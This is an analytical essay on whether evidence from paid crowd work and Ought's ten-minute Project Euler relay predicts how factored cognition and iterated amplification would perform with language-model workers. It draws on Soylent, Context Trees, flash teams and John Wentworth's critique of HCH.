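# Whether results from human crowdsourcing predict how factored cognition works with language models

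## How people and language models are used to do divided work

Factored cognition is a proposed way of answering hard questions by splitting them into small pieces, each of which a separate worker can solve without knowing what the whole question is about. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran a project under that name and in 2018 was preparing to try the idea with groups of people. Today a program can send each piece to a language model and assemble the replies. It is still unclear how well results with people predict what such programs can do.

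Most experience with dividing work among people comes from crowd work, in which many people, usually strangers to one another, do small paid tasks online through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A much smaller part comes from experiments by Ought and its collaborators, who had AI in mind from the start and used people as stand-ins because the machine learning of the time could not do the steps. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists Ought's project among earlier work that combined AI safety with social science, and recommends more such work, especially for tasks that machine learning could not yet do.

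### One question, three ways of dividing it

Suppose a hundred-page report on a city's new bus lanes opens with the claim that the lanes cut commuting times by a fifth. A careful reader might need a day to check whether the rest of the report supports that claim. The alternative is to divide the job among several workers, which requires deciding who splits it, what each worker sees, and who combines the answers.

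With a crowd, the person who posts and pays for the work usually settles all of this beforehand by writing a workflow, a fixed plan of steps. For the bus-lane report, one worker per page copies out every sentence that bears on travel times. A second group marks each sentence as supporting the claim, undercutting it or irrelevant. A third group checks the marks, and the person who posted the work (or one last worker) reads the tally and writes the verdict. No worker sees more than a page and some instructions. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues write in *Break It Down* that unskilled workers with limited commitment can together finish jobs that none of them could do individually. Their example is a large set of photographs, which is hard to rank outright but easy to sort through many comparisons of two photographs, each of which a worker can make without seeing the rest. The bus-lane report is harder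 to divide. Page 12 might define "commuting time" in a way that changes the meaning of a table on page 80, and no worker in this workflow would see both pages.

The second arrangement is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", an idealisation from AI safety research. As Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), one model of a good answer to a question is the answer a person would give if they could put subquestions to copies of themselves, who could put subquestions to further copies, and so on. Nobody writes a plan for the whole tree. For example, the person at the top reads the headline claim and asks one copy how the report defines commuting time. The copy replies that the definition covers only bus passengers, so she asks another copy whether car journeys got slower, a question she could not have planned. Each copy splits its own question and combines the answers it gets, and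 the copy that reads the table on page 80 may never know about the headline claim.

HCH is an ideal because nobody has copies of themselves to consult. Approximations replace the copies with other people or with a model that imitates how the person would answer. They also need a way for a worker to handle a document too long to read. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, consider a small question about a hundred-page design document. They propose letting the person look at small parts of the document as needed, and hope that lower-level questions will depend on less and less of it, until they concern only isolated facts. Ought's first prototype, a web application named Mosaic, supported trees of questions and answers in which pointers could refer to material too long to write out in a question.

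In a pipeline, the third arrangement, model workers do the steps. A model worker is one call to a language model that handles one subtask. A programmer can write the plan in advance, as the crowd organiser did, or can have a first call propose the subquestions and later calls split them further. Each call works from the text the program gives it and whatever the model learned in training. Another call combines the answers, or ordinary code counts them. A pipeline can therefore copy the page-by-page crowd plan or grow like an HCH tree. Evidence from crowds bears most directly on pipelines that copy the crowd plan, because only the workers differ.

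### The Factored Cognition Hypothesis

Ought's work rested on a conjecture about how far such division can go. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, written with Ought's involvement, Goldhaber and Evans say roughly that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them until every piece is self-contained, interpretable and easier than the original. A cognitive task here is one that aims to provide information or answer a question. They call their wording loose, and it doesn't specify which complex tasks can be solved this way or how much work that would take.

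The demanding requirement is that each subtask be self-contained, meaning that someone can solve it without knowing about the broader task. If the broader task is a hard physics problem, a person who has never seen the problem and does not know that physics is involved should be able to solve the subtask. In ordinary teams, people know what their work is for. An engineer who designs a car's battery knows it is for a car and can notice when a specification makes no sense for one.

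The hypothesis also needs a limit on how long one worker may spend, since a worker with a free week could read the entire report and the subtask would become the whole task again. The published wording gives no number, but the accompanying limit is ten minutes, the time Goldhaber and Evans allowed each programmer in an experiment where strangers took turns on the same problem. They expected that on a complex task a worker might spend all ten minutes reading, so most workers could contribute only by solving subtasks that earlier workers had prepared. A reader commenting on their write-up explained that short turns help anyone who wants to train a model to imitate people, because it is possible to collect many samples of what a person does in ten minutes but hardly any of what a person does in ten years.

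The same reader pointed out that the hypothesis is about capability. The safety of a system built from many short, human-like steps is a separate question. But if dividing the work reduces capability too much, developers will have strong incentives to build AI in some other way, and the safety case for division will matter much less in practice.

When one person fills in every node of a question tree, the work on each node isn't really isolated. That person remembers the other nodes and can use that memory to make sense of badly written subquestions without noticing. As of July 2018, Ought had run only informal trials with a single user. It planned sessions with about five participants to learn, using few resources, how much harder the work becomes when people are really cut off from one another.

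### How crowdsourcing differs, on Ought's own account

Goldhaber and Evans considered crowdsourcing a useful source of evidence but called its resemblance to factored cognition superficial. They noted that crowdsourcing projects usually fix the decomposition in advance, while workers in factored cognition must find it as they go. They also noted that contributors to projects such as Wikipedia can build up expertise over years, which a factored cognition worker with ten minutes cannot do.

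Both distinctions affect how useful a crowd result is for predicting factored cognition with language models. If an organiser spent weeks designing a plan that strangers then carried out, the success is partly due to the organiser, who saw the whole task. It is little evidence that the strangers could have devised the plan themselves. A fixed plan also can't adapt to surprises partway through the task, as an HCH tree can, so a crowd that failed with a fixed plan might have succeeded with a flexible one. Wikipedia is weak evidence for factored cognition, however good its articles are, because a long-serving editor can read an entire article and remember last year's arguments about it. A stranger who does two minutes of paid labelling is much closer to the worker that the hypothesis describes.

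A language model used as a worker can begin a call with no memory of the project, like the stranger, but it also brings broad knowledge from training, a little like the editor, so it matches neither of them well.

### Amplification and distillation

AI safety researchers became interested in divided work because some tasks are hard to train AI systems on. A learning system needs a signal of how well it is doing. A program can supply that signal for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling images. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, where one person can neither do the task nor judge the result well.

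Iterated amplification, the method described in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), assumes that people can do two things that are easier than the whole task. They can break a piece of the task into clear smaller components, and they can do very small instances of the task directly. In OpenAI's example, the task is to defend a network. A person splits it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. One of the smallest subtasks is to decide whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

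Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. One round goes as follows:

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help.
2. X answers it, giving A₁. H reads the answer and asks the next subquestion, up to a fixed number k.
3. H writes an answer A to the original question in the light of A₁ to A_k.
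4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to give directly the answer that H reached with help.

Steps 1 to 3 are amplification: the overseer has helpers and can answer more than she could alone. Step 4 is what researchers call distillation, because it packs the work of the group into a single model. Then the cycle repeats with the improved X as the helper. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) has a compact notation for the version that relies on imitation. With Amp(M) for a human who answers with access to model M, the procedure is to train M, over and over, to imitate Amp(M). Written as a sequence of models, the aim is

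M_{n+1} ≈ Amp(M_n).

At first X answers at random, so H answers what she can unaided and X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use X's answers to help with slightly harder questions. If every question splits into three subquestions, ten levels of splitting produce a tree with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions in its bottom layer. No one has to run that tree, because each round adds only one level on top of a model that has already learned the levels below. In the limit, if X imitates faithfully, the result approximates HCH.

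The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop with a hand-coded algorithm splitting the problems in place of a person. They used five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Models trained this way learned all five with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers. Training needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Errors built up a little with depth, because a correct answer at one level requires several correct answers from the level below. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments give no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Only experiments with people could address that question, so Ought's plans mattered to the wider programme.

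A buyer of crowd work would want the collaboration to be efficient, but Christiano and colleagues do not require this for amplification. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the group still supplies a training signal worth imitating. A finding that divided work took people five times as long as solo work would therefore count heavily against a business plan but only slightly against amplification. A finding that the group's answers were no better than one member's, however much work the group put in, would count more against amplification.

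Handoffs are a bigger problem for pipelines than for distillation, because a pipeline keeps its tree and repeats every handoff each time it runs. After distillation the tree is gone, and the trained model may solve the task holistically.

### Three meanings of "predict"

People who ask whether the human results predict the model results may have any of three claims in mind. Later sections test each of them.

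1. Failures carry over: where people could not do a task in divided form, pipelines will fail at it as well.
2. Successes carry over: where people with little context managed a task, model workers on the same plan will manage it too.
3. Rankings carry over: where one workflow design beat another with crowds, it will beat it with models, whatever the absolute scores.

These claims are independent enough that one finding can support the first without supporting the second. If a model worker is better than a typical crowd worker in every relevant respect, crowd successes would be a fair guide to its performance, but crowd failures would be a poor one. If a model worker is as able as a person but makes the same mistake on every call, a crowd workflow that succeeded because workers caught one another's mistakes might stop working with it.

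Whether a crowd's failure predicts a language model's failure depends largely on why the crowd failed. The crowd may have got the bus-lane question wrong because pages 12 and 80 make sense only together, which should cause problems for any worker, human or model, that sees one page at a time. Or the workers may have run out of time halfway down a dense page, in which case the failure reflects human reading speed. Reports of failed experiments do not always include enough detail to distinguish these causes.

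Crowd results can predict which of two plans will work better with models even if they don't predict how accurate either plan will be. Suppose one plan for checking a report reaches the right verdict 60% of the time with crowd workers and another does so 45% of the time, while with models the figures are 95% and 90%. The crowd scores rank the plans correctly but are far below the models' accuracy. The ranking is enough for a designer who only wants to know which plan to try first.

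*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) is the fullest attempt here to apply crowdsourcing designs to language models. It builds a design space from research on crowd workflows and on chains of model calls, and adapts crowd workflows for models in three case studies. It found that chains need more support than crowd workflows do in designing subtasks and validating answers, partly because random variation between calls to a model differs from the diversity of a group of people. Model calls are also cheap and fast enough to make practical some techniques that researchers had studied with crowds but found too expensive. If the rankings of designs from crowd experiments don't hold for models, the most likely exceptions are designs that benefited from human variety, such as asking ten workers the same question and taking the majority answer.

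## What dividing work gained and cost with paid crowds

Paid crowds have trimmed prose, proofread essays, written encyclopedia articles and rated the scenes of a film, with each worker doing a small part. Several of these projects compared the divided work with an alternative, and any forecast about language-model pipelines has to start from those comparisons. Dividing the work often raised quality, but it also took more time and money, and on some jobs it failed.

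### Find-Fix-Verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sends a writer's text to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its Shortn feature trims wordy passages, and its Crowdproof feature corrects spelling, grammar and style.

"Soylent: A Word Processor with a Crowd Inside" gives a rule of thumb that about 30% of what workers return on open-ended tasks is poor. Some workers do as little as they can for the fee. One who was asked to proofread an error-filled paragraph about *Of Mice and Men* inserted a single character. Others do too much, like the worker who was asked to reword a phrase and put in ten near-synonyms in a row, which left the sentence ungrammatical. Workers also add mistakes, such as changing the text to call the novel a movie.

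Find-Fix-Verify is a workflow that Bernstein and colleagues designed around these failings. In Shortn it runs as follows:

1. **Find.** Up to ten workers each mark places in a paragraph that could be shorter. A place goes forward only if at least 20% of them agree on it, which means two out of ten. This guards against the lazy worker, who tends to pick whatever is easiest or comes first, and against one person's odd opinion.
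2. **Fix.** Three to five workers see the paragraph with one of those places highlighted, and they can edit only that place. A lazy worker can't move to an easier problem, and an overeager one can't rewrite the surroundings.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers flag rewrites that contain errors or change the meaning, and a majority vote removes them. This guards against mistakes that the fixers introduced. The software bars fixers from this stage so that nobody can vote for their own work.

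The Fix stage uses several people because they are less likely to all do poor work than one person is. If each fixer has a 30% chance of doing poor work, and they err independently, the chance that all three do is 0.3³, or 2.7%. With five fixers it is about 0.2%. The workers may be less independent than this assumes, since Microsoft Research's *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results in reversal of platform design assumptions* describes a surprising amount of collaboration among them.

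Bernstein and colleagues ran Shortn on five texts, from a rambling email to dense technical writing, with 24 paragraphs in all. It cut the texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average price of $1.41 a paragraph. The work took a median of just under two minutes across the three stages, but waiting for workers to accept the tasks took a median of 18.5 minutes. That delay reflected the labour market of the time. According to a commentary printed in 2015 with a new version of their paper, recruitment by then took seconds.

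The checking was weaker than the design suggests. Fixers suggested 126 ways of shortening the texts, 37 of them ungrammatical. The verifiers removed 19 of those 37, but also 15 good suggestions. The share of ungrammatical suggestions fell from 29% to about 20%, and the writer lost one good suggestion in six.

In Crowdproof, the verifiers instead chose the best correction for each error. The suggestions were worse, with 28 of 62 ungrammatical, but the chosen corrections fixed 29 of the 33 errors that the crowd had flagged. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that workers are much better at verifying than at writing. Given the Shortn figures, it seems safer to conclude more narrowly that workers are good at picking one sound answer from several but only moderately good at judging every answer on its own.

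Crowdproof found 33 of the 49 errors in five texts, and Word's grammar checker found 15. Together they found 82%, because they tended to catch different errors. Crowdproof cost an average of $3.40 a paragraph, mainly because these paragraphs needed so much correction. Neither test included one person editing the whole text alone, so the tests show that a workflow can get usable editing out of unreliable workers, but not whether dividing the job worked better than giving it to a single careful reader.

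### Where divided work did better than whole tasks

In 2011, researchers had crowd workers write five encyclopedia articles about New York City in three steps. One worker wrote an outline with headings such as "brief history" and "getting around". For each heading, several workers each submitted one fact with a link to its source, and another worker then turned those facts into a paragraph. Software joined the paragraphs together. An article took 36 small tasks on average and cost $3.26.

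For comparison, the researchers paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Fifteen other workers rated each article on a five-point scale for its facts, language and structure, and for how much they liked it. The divided articles averaged 4.01, the solo articles averaged 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia entry scored 3.95. The divided articles also varied less in quality, and fewer of them were bad.

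Thirteen articles on one city are a small sample, and the difference in average quality was barely statistically significant (p = .05). The divided articles were also much longer (658 words against 393), and raters may have preferred them for their length. The greater consistency is perhaps the more useful finding. When dozens of people contribute to an article, a careless worker spoils only a small part of it instead of the whole, unless that worker writes the outline.

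The same researchers asked a crowd to build a table comparing cars for a suburban family. Some workers proposed the criteria and the cars, others collected facts for each cell, and others condensed those facts into a sentence. The table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. The researchers could not get even one worker to make a similar table alone, although they offered more than they had paid the whole group. A patient person could presumably do it in an afternoon, so dividing the work helped because workers on that market were unwilling to take on the whole job.

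Cheng and colleagues compared whole tasks with small ones for arithmetic, sorting and transcription. Splitting the work improved the results and the workers' experience, but it took longer overall, probably in part because each small task needs its own start and finish. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that small tasks may hold up better under interruption. A worker returning to a small task has little to reconstruct, but may have to find their place again in a long calculation. All three kinds of work are easy to split, so the quality gain may not extend to jobs whose parts depend on one another.

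A set structure has helped skilled workers too. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues organised paid experts into sequences of linked tasks, and software managed the handoffs. These teams finished their projects in half the work time of teams that managed themselves. Dividing work therefore does more than compensate for workers' lack of interest. But the experts' tasks were far larger than a crowd worker's, and each expert had years of training.

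### Telling the causes apart

Divided work can fail because of the worker, who may be careless, distracted or short of knowledge. It can also fail because of communication, when a worker never receives something that another person knows or another page contains, or because of the task, if no way of dividing it would work. The best way to find the cause of a failure is to change one of these and keep the others the same.

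Another Soylent experiment shows that guessing is unreliable. Office staff and students wrote their own requests to the crowd, and one asked for a picture and proof that it had a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse. Workers read far enough to learn that they needed a picture, found one and left. Requesters who put the licence in the task's title did get what they wanted from the same pool of workers, which suggests that the wording of the request mattered, even though the failure looked like laziness. *Designing LLM Chains* also lists sensitivity to small changes in instructions as a limitation of crowd workers.

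Four limits recur in the crowd studies, and they have different causes.

### Lost context

Some judgments about a part depend on the whole. To pick out the most important scenes in a novel, a worker has to know how the plot develops, but reading the novel takes hours. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) tried to give workers that knowledge without having them read the whole novel. Workers summarise small pieces of the story, then combine those summaries into summaries of larger pieces, until a tree of summaries covers the whole story. A worker rating a single scene can then use the summaries to judge how much the scene matters.

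Verroios and Bernstein tested the method on a 4,000-word story and a 100-minute film. Workers with the tree rated scenes nearly as accurately as workers who had seen everything, and much more accurately than workers who saw separate segments. Of the four limits, this one has the clearest evidence about its cause. The task was the same and the workers were still crowd workers, but better information removed most of the loss, so the cause was mainly communication. They also had a crowd solve a hierarchical puzzle of 462,000 interlocking pieces, so the approach is not confined to stories.

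Summarising should work less well when nobody can tell in advance which details matter. A summary of a story will usually keep the turns of the plot, which are what a reader needs to judge importance. But in the bus-lane report, whoever summarises page 12 might leave out the definition that the table on page 80 depends on. Part of the failure would then come from the task, because that worker could pass on the right detail only by knowing what the page 80 worker will need.

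Workers can lack context even when they see the same text. In a passage of technical writing, Shortn assigned two nearby cuts to different people. One removed a main phrase and the other a parenthetical, and the results didn't match. Both workers could see the paragraph but not each other's edits. This was another failure of communication, and a final worker who read the combined text could probably have fixed it.

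A worker's lack of knowledge can cause failures that look much like those caused by seeing too little of the document. Crowdproof caught only 5 of the 12 errors in a text by someone writing in a second language. One problem was that the workers did not know what a GUI (graphical user interface) was, so they could not tell that the writer meant the plural. Showing them more of the document would have helped only if it explained the term.

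Some omissions have little to do with dividing the work. The researchers behind the New York articles also had a crowd write parts of a news story about a scientific paper on popular music. The paper found that social influence helps determine which songs succeed, and that successes are very hard to predict. None of the crowd's openings or descriptions mentioned the second finding. The workers' narrow view may not explain this, since one of the paper's authors remarked that many professional reporters had missed it too.

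### Poor splitting by the workers themselves

In the New York experiment, one worker wrote each outline and all later workers followed it. One article began with a bad outline, which harmed the later steps. In such a workflow, a poor division of the work can do more damage than a poor fact because it can spoil the whole article rather than one sentence.

The researchers then tested a remedy. They asked 20 workers to write outlines for an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Another 20 workers each received three of these outlines and combined their elements into a new one, without adding anything. When other workers compared merged and original outlines, they chose the merged one 61% of the time. They preferred seven of the original outlines in 35% of comparisons or fewer, while no merged outline did worse than 35%.

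Differences in quality between outlines like these seem to come mostly from the workers. Everyone had the same topic and instructions, but some people wrote poor outlines, and drawing on three people's work removed the worst results. The experiment measured which outlines people preferred but didn't check whether those outlines led to better articles. An outline for an encyclopedia article is also easy to get roughly right. The sections hardly depend on one another, which is why software could join the paragraphs without further editing.

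The news story was harder, so the researchers split the work themselves, going through several versions with two professional journalists. At first they gave workers the whole paper and asked for the single most important thing a general reader should know, which was too much for one task. The task worked once they replaced the full text with the paper's abstract and added an example abstract with the news opening written from it. The final plan had 31 subtasks, used 262 worker judgments and cost about $100.

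Raters with different expertise, including a journalist and an author of the paper, scored the openings on a seven-point scale. The best received 6.25 and the worst 1.25. Crowd workers could evidently do the steps at least some of the time. The study gives no reason to think the workers could have designed the steps, since the people who did had read the paper and could revise the plan when a step failed.

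It is unclear why crowds would struggle to split a hard task. The cause might be the workers, who may lack the skill or be unwilling to read enough. Or it might be largely the task, if a good split requires an understanding of the whole that nobody can acquire in a few minutes. The outline experiment can't settle this because its task was easy to split, and the news experiment can't because the crowd didn't attempt the overall split.

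### Paying for redundancy and checks

Most of Shortn's cost came from repeating work. Workers earned 8 cents for a Find task, 5 cents for a Fix and 4 cents for a Verify. A typical paragraph had two places to trim. Having one person find both and one person fix each, with no checking, would have cost 18 cents, but the actual average was nearly eight times that. Across all stages, such a paragraph needed 18 to 30 paid tasks.

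Shortn needs several fixers mainly because any one of them has a substantial chance of doing poor work, and it needs verifiers because the fixers introduce errors. Under the simple calculation given earlier, one fixer with a 2.7% chance of poor work would be as useful as three with a 30% chance each, and verifiers would have far less to do.

Higher pay might not have produced such a worker. In the experience of Bernstein and colleagues, lower pay slowed the later stages but did not affect quality. At one cent a task, a paragraph would have cost 30 cents. The car table is consistent with this, since nobody did the whole job even for a larger payment. The problem seems to have been effort and attention, which pay did little to change within the range these researchers tried.

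Some of the expense would remain even if every worker were perfectly diligent. Everyone who works on a paragraph has to read at least part of it before adding anything, and that reading time is a handoff cost. Somebody should also check that separate edits fit together, even when each is good, as the two mismatched cuts in the technical passage show. Both costs come from communication, and both grow as the pieces get smaller. The researchers behind the New York articles gave the extreme case of dividing an article into independent sentences and then paying workers to merge arbitrary sentences into paragraphs, which would probably cost more than it was worth.

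Redundancy also works only for tasks where workers can recognise a better answer. They can quickly choose between two corrections of a sentence, but to choose between two verdicts on the bus-lane report they might have to read the report, and checking would then take as much effort as the original work. Better workers would not remove this part of the effort, because it comes from the task itself.

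### Plans that cannot adapt

Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that crowd workflows constrain complex work. Someone designing a product may find halfway through that the original idea won't sell, so the remaining steps are wrong. A worker on a fixed plan can then complete the assigned step well without contributing anything useful.

Retelny (2017), in *Expert crowdsourcing with flash teams and organizations*, gives two reasons why crowds on sites like Mechanical Turk had been unable to do web development and design. The work requires deep knowledge of the subject, and it can't be split into small, independent tasks that anyone could do. Replacing the crowd with experts would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

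Experts on a fixed plan got further, but they also met a limit. According to slides by Bernstein (2017), the structured teams could improve an interface or build a quick prototype, but could not design a product or engineer finished software. To reach these larger goals, his group looked for a process that was structured enough for computation to help but still left people enough freedom, and did not find one. In Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*, he says that open-ended and complex goals "simply cannot be predefined". This is one group's account of what it could not build, so it is weaker evidence than a measured comparison. Still, the limit remained after the workers changed, which suggests that the workers were not its main cause.

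The group next changed how the work was planned. Flash organisations are large groups of online experts who can reorganise themselves as the work proceeds. They took on product design, software development and game production. These tasks could not be divided in a way fixed in advance, but people could still divide the work among themselves as they went along.

Replanning has helped ordinary crowd workers too. Mechanical Turk workers using one system for writing short stories alternated between choosing a broad goal for the draft and splitting that goal into specific edits. Their stories were better than those from a workflow where workers improved a draft in successive rounds. No experts were involved, so the gain most likely came from letting the workers decide what the draft needed next.

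Neither project is close to factored cognition, however. The members of a flash organisation know what they are building. The story writers needed at least some view of the whole draft to choose a sensible goal for it, and this was feasible because the stories were short. On a longer work, whoever revises the plan would have to rely on other people's summaries, like the person rating scenes in a novel.

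## The case that the limits seen with people will carry over to models

Those who expect the limits seen with people to carry over to language models rely mainly on an experiment by Ought. The players were volunteers who could program and could plan the work as they liked, yet they solved few of the problems they started. When a paid crowd fails at a divided task, careless workers or a rigid plan may be to blame, but neither explanation fits Ought's result well.

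People who expect the limits to carry over think most of the loss in performance comes from dividing the task, because passing on what earlier workers found takes time and leaves out details. Language models would face the same difficulty, so a pipeline of them should fail on the tasks that people could not do when the work was divided.

### Ten-minute turns on Project Euler

The experiment began as a game that Buck Shlegeris proposed after reading Paul Christiano's posts on amplification. A team receives one hard programming problem. Each player works on it for ten minutes, writes down whatever the next player should know, and leaves. Shlegeris imagined the players keeping a task list at the top of their notes, so that a new player could start on the first task without mastering the rest. He guessed that building the visible part of an app this way would take him less than twice as long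 as usual. He thought that translating a complicated English sentence into good French without translation tools might be impossible in ten-minute pieces, however many copies of himself took part, though he admitted that it would take him a long time in any format.

Ought ran the relay from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. According to Goldhaber and Evans, one of their players working alone needs 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

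The first player saw only the problem, made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when a player computed an answer that the Project Euler website confirmed.

The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Many of the relays were short. Only 25 of the 40 ran to more than five players, because a small number of volunteers did much of the work and there were not enough of them to keep 40 relays going. Goldhaber and Evans describe how four of the relays went:

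| Problem | Work put in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 attempts | Solved; players built quickly on earlier work |
| Empty Chairs | 7 players | Unsolved; the mathematics improved from turn to turn |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 attempts | Unsolved; the answer was off by one part in a hundred million |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | Unsolved; substantial progress, but one line of code was wrong |

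### How much slower the relay was

On the four problems that the relays solved, players spent a total of 240 minutes, about 1.7 times the 141 minutes that one person working alone spent. That seems like a modest increase.

The extra time could have gone to reading notes. Suppose each player reads for r minutes of a ten-minute turn and then works as fast as a solo programmer. The slowdown is then 10/(10 − r), so a slowdown of 1.7 means a little over four minutes of reading per turn. If the notes take eight minutes to read, the slowdown is five times, and at nine minutes it is ten times. A player who needs all ten minutes to read adds nothing, and more players don't help unless somebody shortens the notes. Some of this slowdown depends on how fast people read, so a faster reader would lose less time.

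The figure of 1.7 makes the relay look better than it was because it includes only relays that finished, and problems that were easy to hand over were more likely to be finished. It leaves out the 41 turns, nearly seven hours of work, spent on Pandigital Step Numbers. The four solved problems also took a solo worker only about 35 minutes on average, towards the easy end of the 20 to 90 minutes that Goldhaber and Evans give.

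Dividing all 48 hours among the four solutions gives a much worse figure of 12 hours per solution, about 20 times the average solo time. This overstates the slowdown, since the unfinished relays had produced some useful work and many of them ran out of players. For a typical problem, the slowdown was probably between 1.7 and 20 times, although on some problems further turns might never have produced an answer.

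Goldhaber and Evans warn against comparing the relay and solo times directly, because they hadn't set up a rigorous comparison and most players took part in too few relays to have much chance to get better at dividing the work. They conclude that relays with inexperienced players are probably less efficient on Project Euler problems, but they don't conclude that the approach is much less efficient in general.

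### What went wrong during a turn

One player later said that some problems were quick to understand, and that it was possible to follow earlier players' work and continue it. Other problems came with a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes.

The same player made the most progress when somebody had already written down a specific next step. On one problem about prime numbers, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number was prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The Factored Cognition Hypothesis requires self-contained subtasks of this kind, and this one worked. But players often inherited a problem for which nobody had prepared such a subtask, and they had little time left to prepare one themselves.

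Players tried to fix this as they went, using square brackets and strikethroughs to mark which notes a newcomer could skip. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, some spent their turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. This presumably helped whoever came next, but nobody worked on the mathematics during those turns.

The bug in Pandigital Step Numbers shows a different weakness. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9, and neighbouring digits in a step number differ by one. The program used a row of true-or-false flags to record which digits a number contained, and one line wrongly set the flag for the first digit to false. The error survived until the last of the 41 players. Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the failure, because ten minutes was too short to find one wrong line in such a large and complex problem.

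As the player quoted above remarked, finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code. Someone who knows only the code sees a flag set to false and has no reason to question it. An earlier player would have struggled to write a self-contained instruction that led a newcomer to this line, because they would have needed to know roughly where the mistake was.

The relay had no separate checking stage, however. A workflow like Soylent's, with separate workers to verify each step, might have caught the bug. A player could have run the program on a small version of the problem and compared the result with a count done by hand, which requires less understanding than reading the code. So the 41-player chain is good evidence that passing work through many capable people is not enough to ensure they find an error, but weaker evidence that no division of the work could have found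 it.

The relay also differs from factored cognition in that players worked one after another on a single growing document, while each worker in an HCH tree receives only a subquestion. Workers in a tree are spared most of the reading, but whoever writes a subquestion has to include everything needed to answer it. Goldhaber and Evans say the relay will be less relevant if dividing the work into a tree turns out to matter, and Ought later ran experiments with trees in 2019.

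### Wentworth's reading of the relay

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the relay had failed just as anyone with experience of a real company should have expected. He called his post an uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions, and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. The post's confident tone therefore doesn't reliably show how sure he was on reflection.

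He heard about the relay from a participant. In this version, each turn lasted five minutes, though he wasn't certain of the number. The shared document was mostly useless, people kept repeating one another's work, and little of the progress carried over from one turn to the next. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

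Wentworth says this account basically matches the published one, but the two differ in important ways. In the published account, turns lasted ten minutes, players on Prize Strings built on earlier work and reached the right answer, and seven people gradually improved a piece of mathematics on Empty Chairs. Goldhaber and Evans don't mention a lone solver. If one talented player had produced all four solutions unaided, even the successes would be no evidence for dividing the work, but their description of Prize Strings suggests that at least one solution was a joint effort.

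He also recalls that in the summer of 2019 he heard about HCH and a "then-upcoming" Ought experiment, and expected the experiment to fail. But the relay had ended in November 2018. Either he was thinking of Ought's later experiments or he has the date wrong, so his prediction shouldn't count as a successful forecast of the relay.

None of this affects his main argument, which doesn't depend on the relay. It rests on how organisations work.

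### Coordination among people who mean well

Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". A defender of HCH would reply that real bureaucracies suffer from office politics, while everyone in the HCH tree wants to help answer the question. Wentworth answers that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and want to help too. He has worked at startups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems even though hardly anyone was trying to get credit.

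His earlier essay *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* gives examples of coordination failing even though nobody acts in bad faith. A car dealership's marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones when customers call. During the American invasion of Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an army officer who needed to reach the marines had to find a pay phone and call through a base in the United States.

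Wentworth also argues from high pay that coordination is hard. Entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers spend most of their time getting other people to work together, and these jobs pay well. Within each job, people who handle more complicated coordination tend to earn more.

High pay has other possible explanations, though. A commenter on the essay pointed out that coordinators often rely on things that are themselves scarce, such as land, money, personal connections or legal privileges. Many of the examples also involve finding the right person to deal with. A small doily company has to find buyers, and Google earns money by matching users with websites. A worker in an HCH tree doesn't have this problem, because it can always get another copy to answer a question. The car dealership and radio examples are closer to the relay, where the information existed but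 didn't reach the person who needed it.

Another of his essays, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, explains why two people may fail to get information across even when they talk directly. He uses "interface" to mean whatever translates between two ways of organising the same thing. He once listened to a designer and an engineer spend half an hour on a small change to a web page. The designer wanted to put one item at the top and leave everything else where it was. The engineer insisted that this would push everything else down. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down, so each was right about their own tools.

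Both of them at least knew that they were failing to communicate. When neither side notices, the mistake goes into the work.

Organisations deal with this by employing people who understand both sides, such as a project manager who can talk to designers and engineers. A 1986 American law required military officers to serve alongside other branches before they could rise beyond a certain rank. Commanders opposed it at first but praised it after the first Iraq war. These remedies work by giving one person knowledge of several parts of the job. Factored cognition requires subtasks that people can solve without such knowledge, so it gives up one of the main ways organisations cope. This seems to support Wentworth more strongly than the salaries do.

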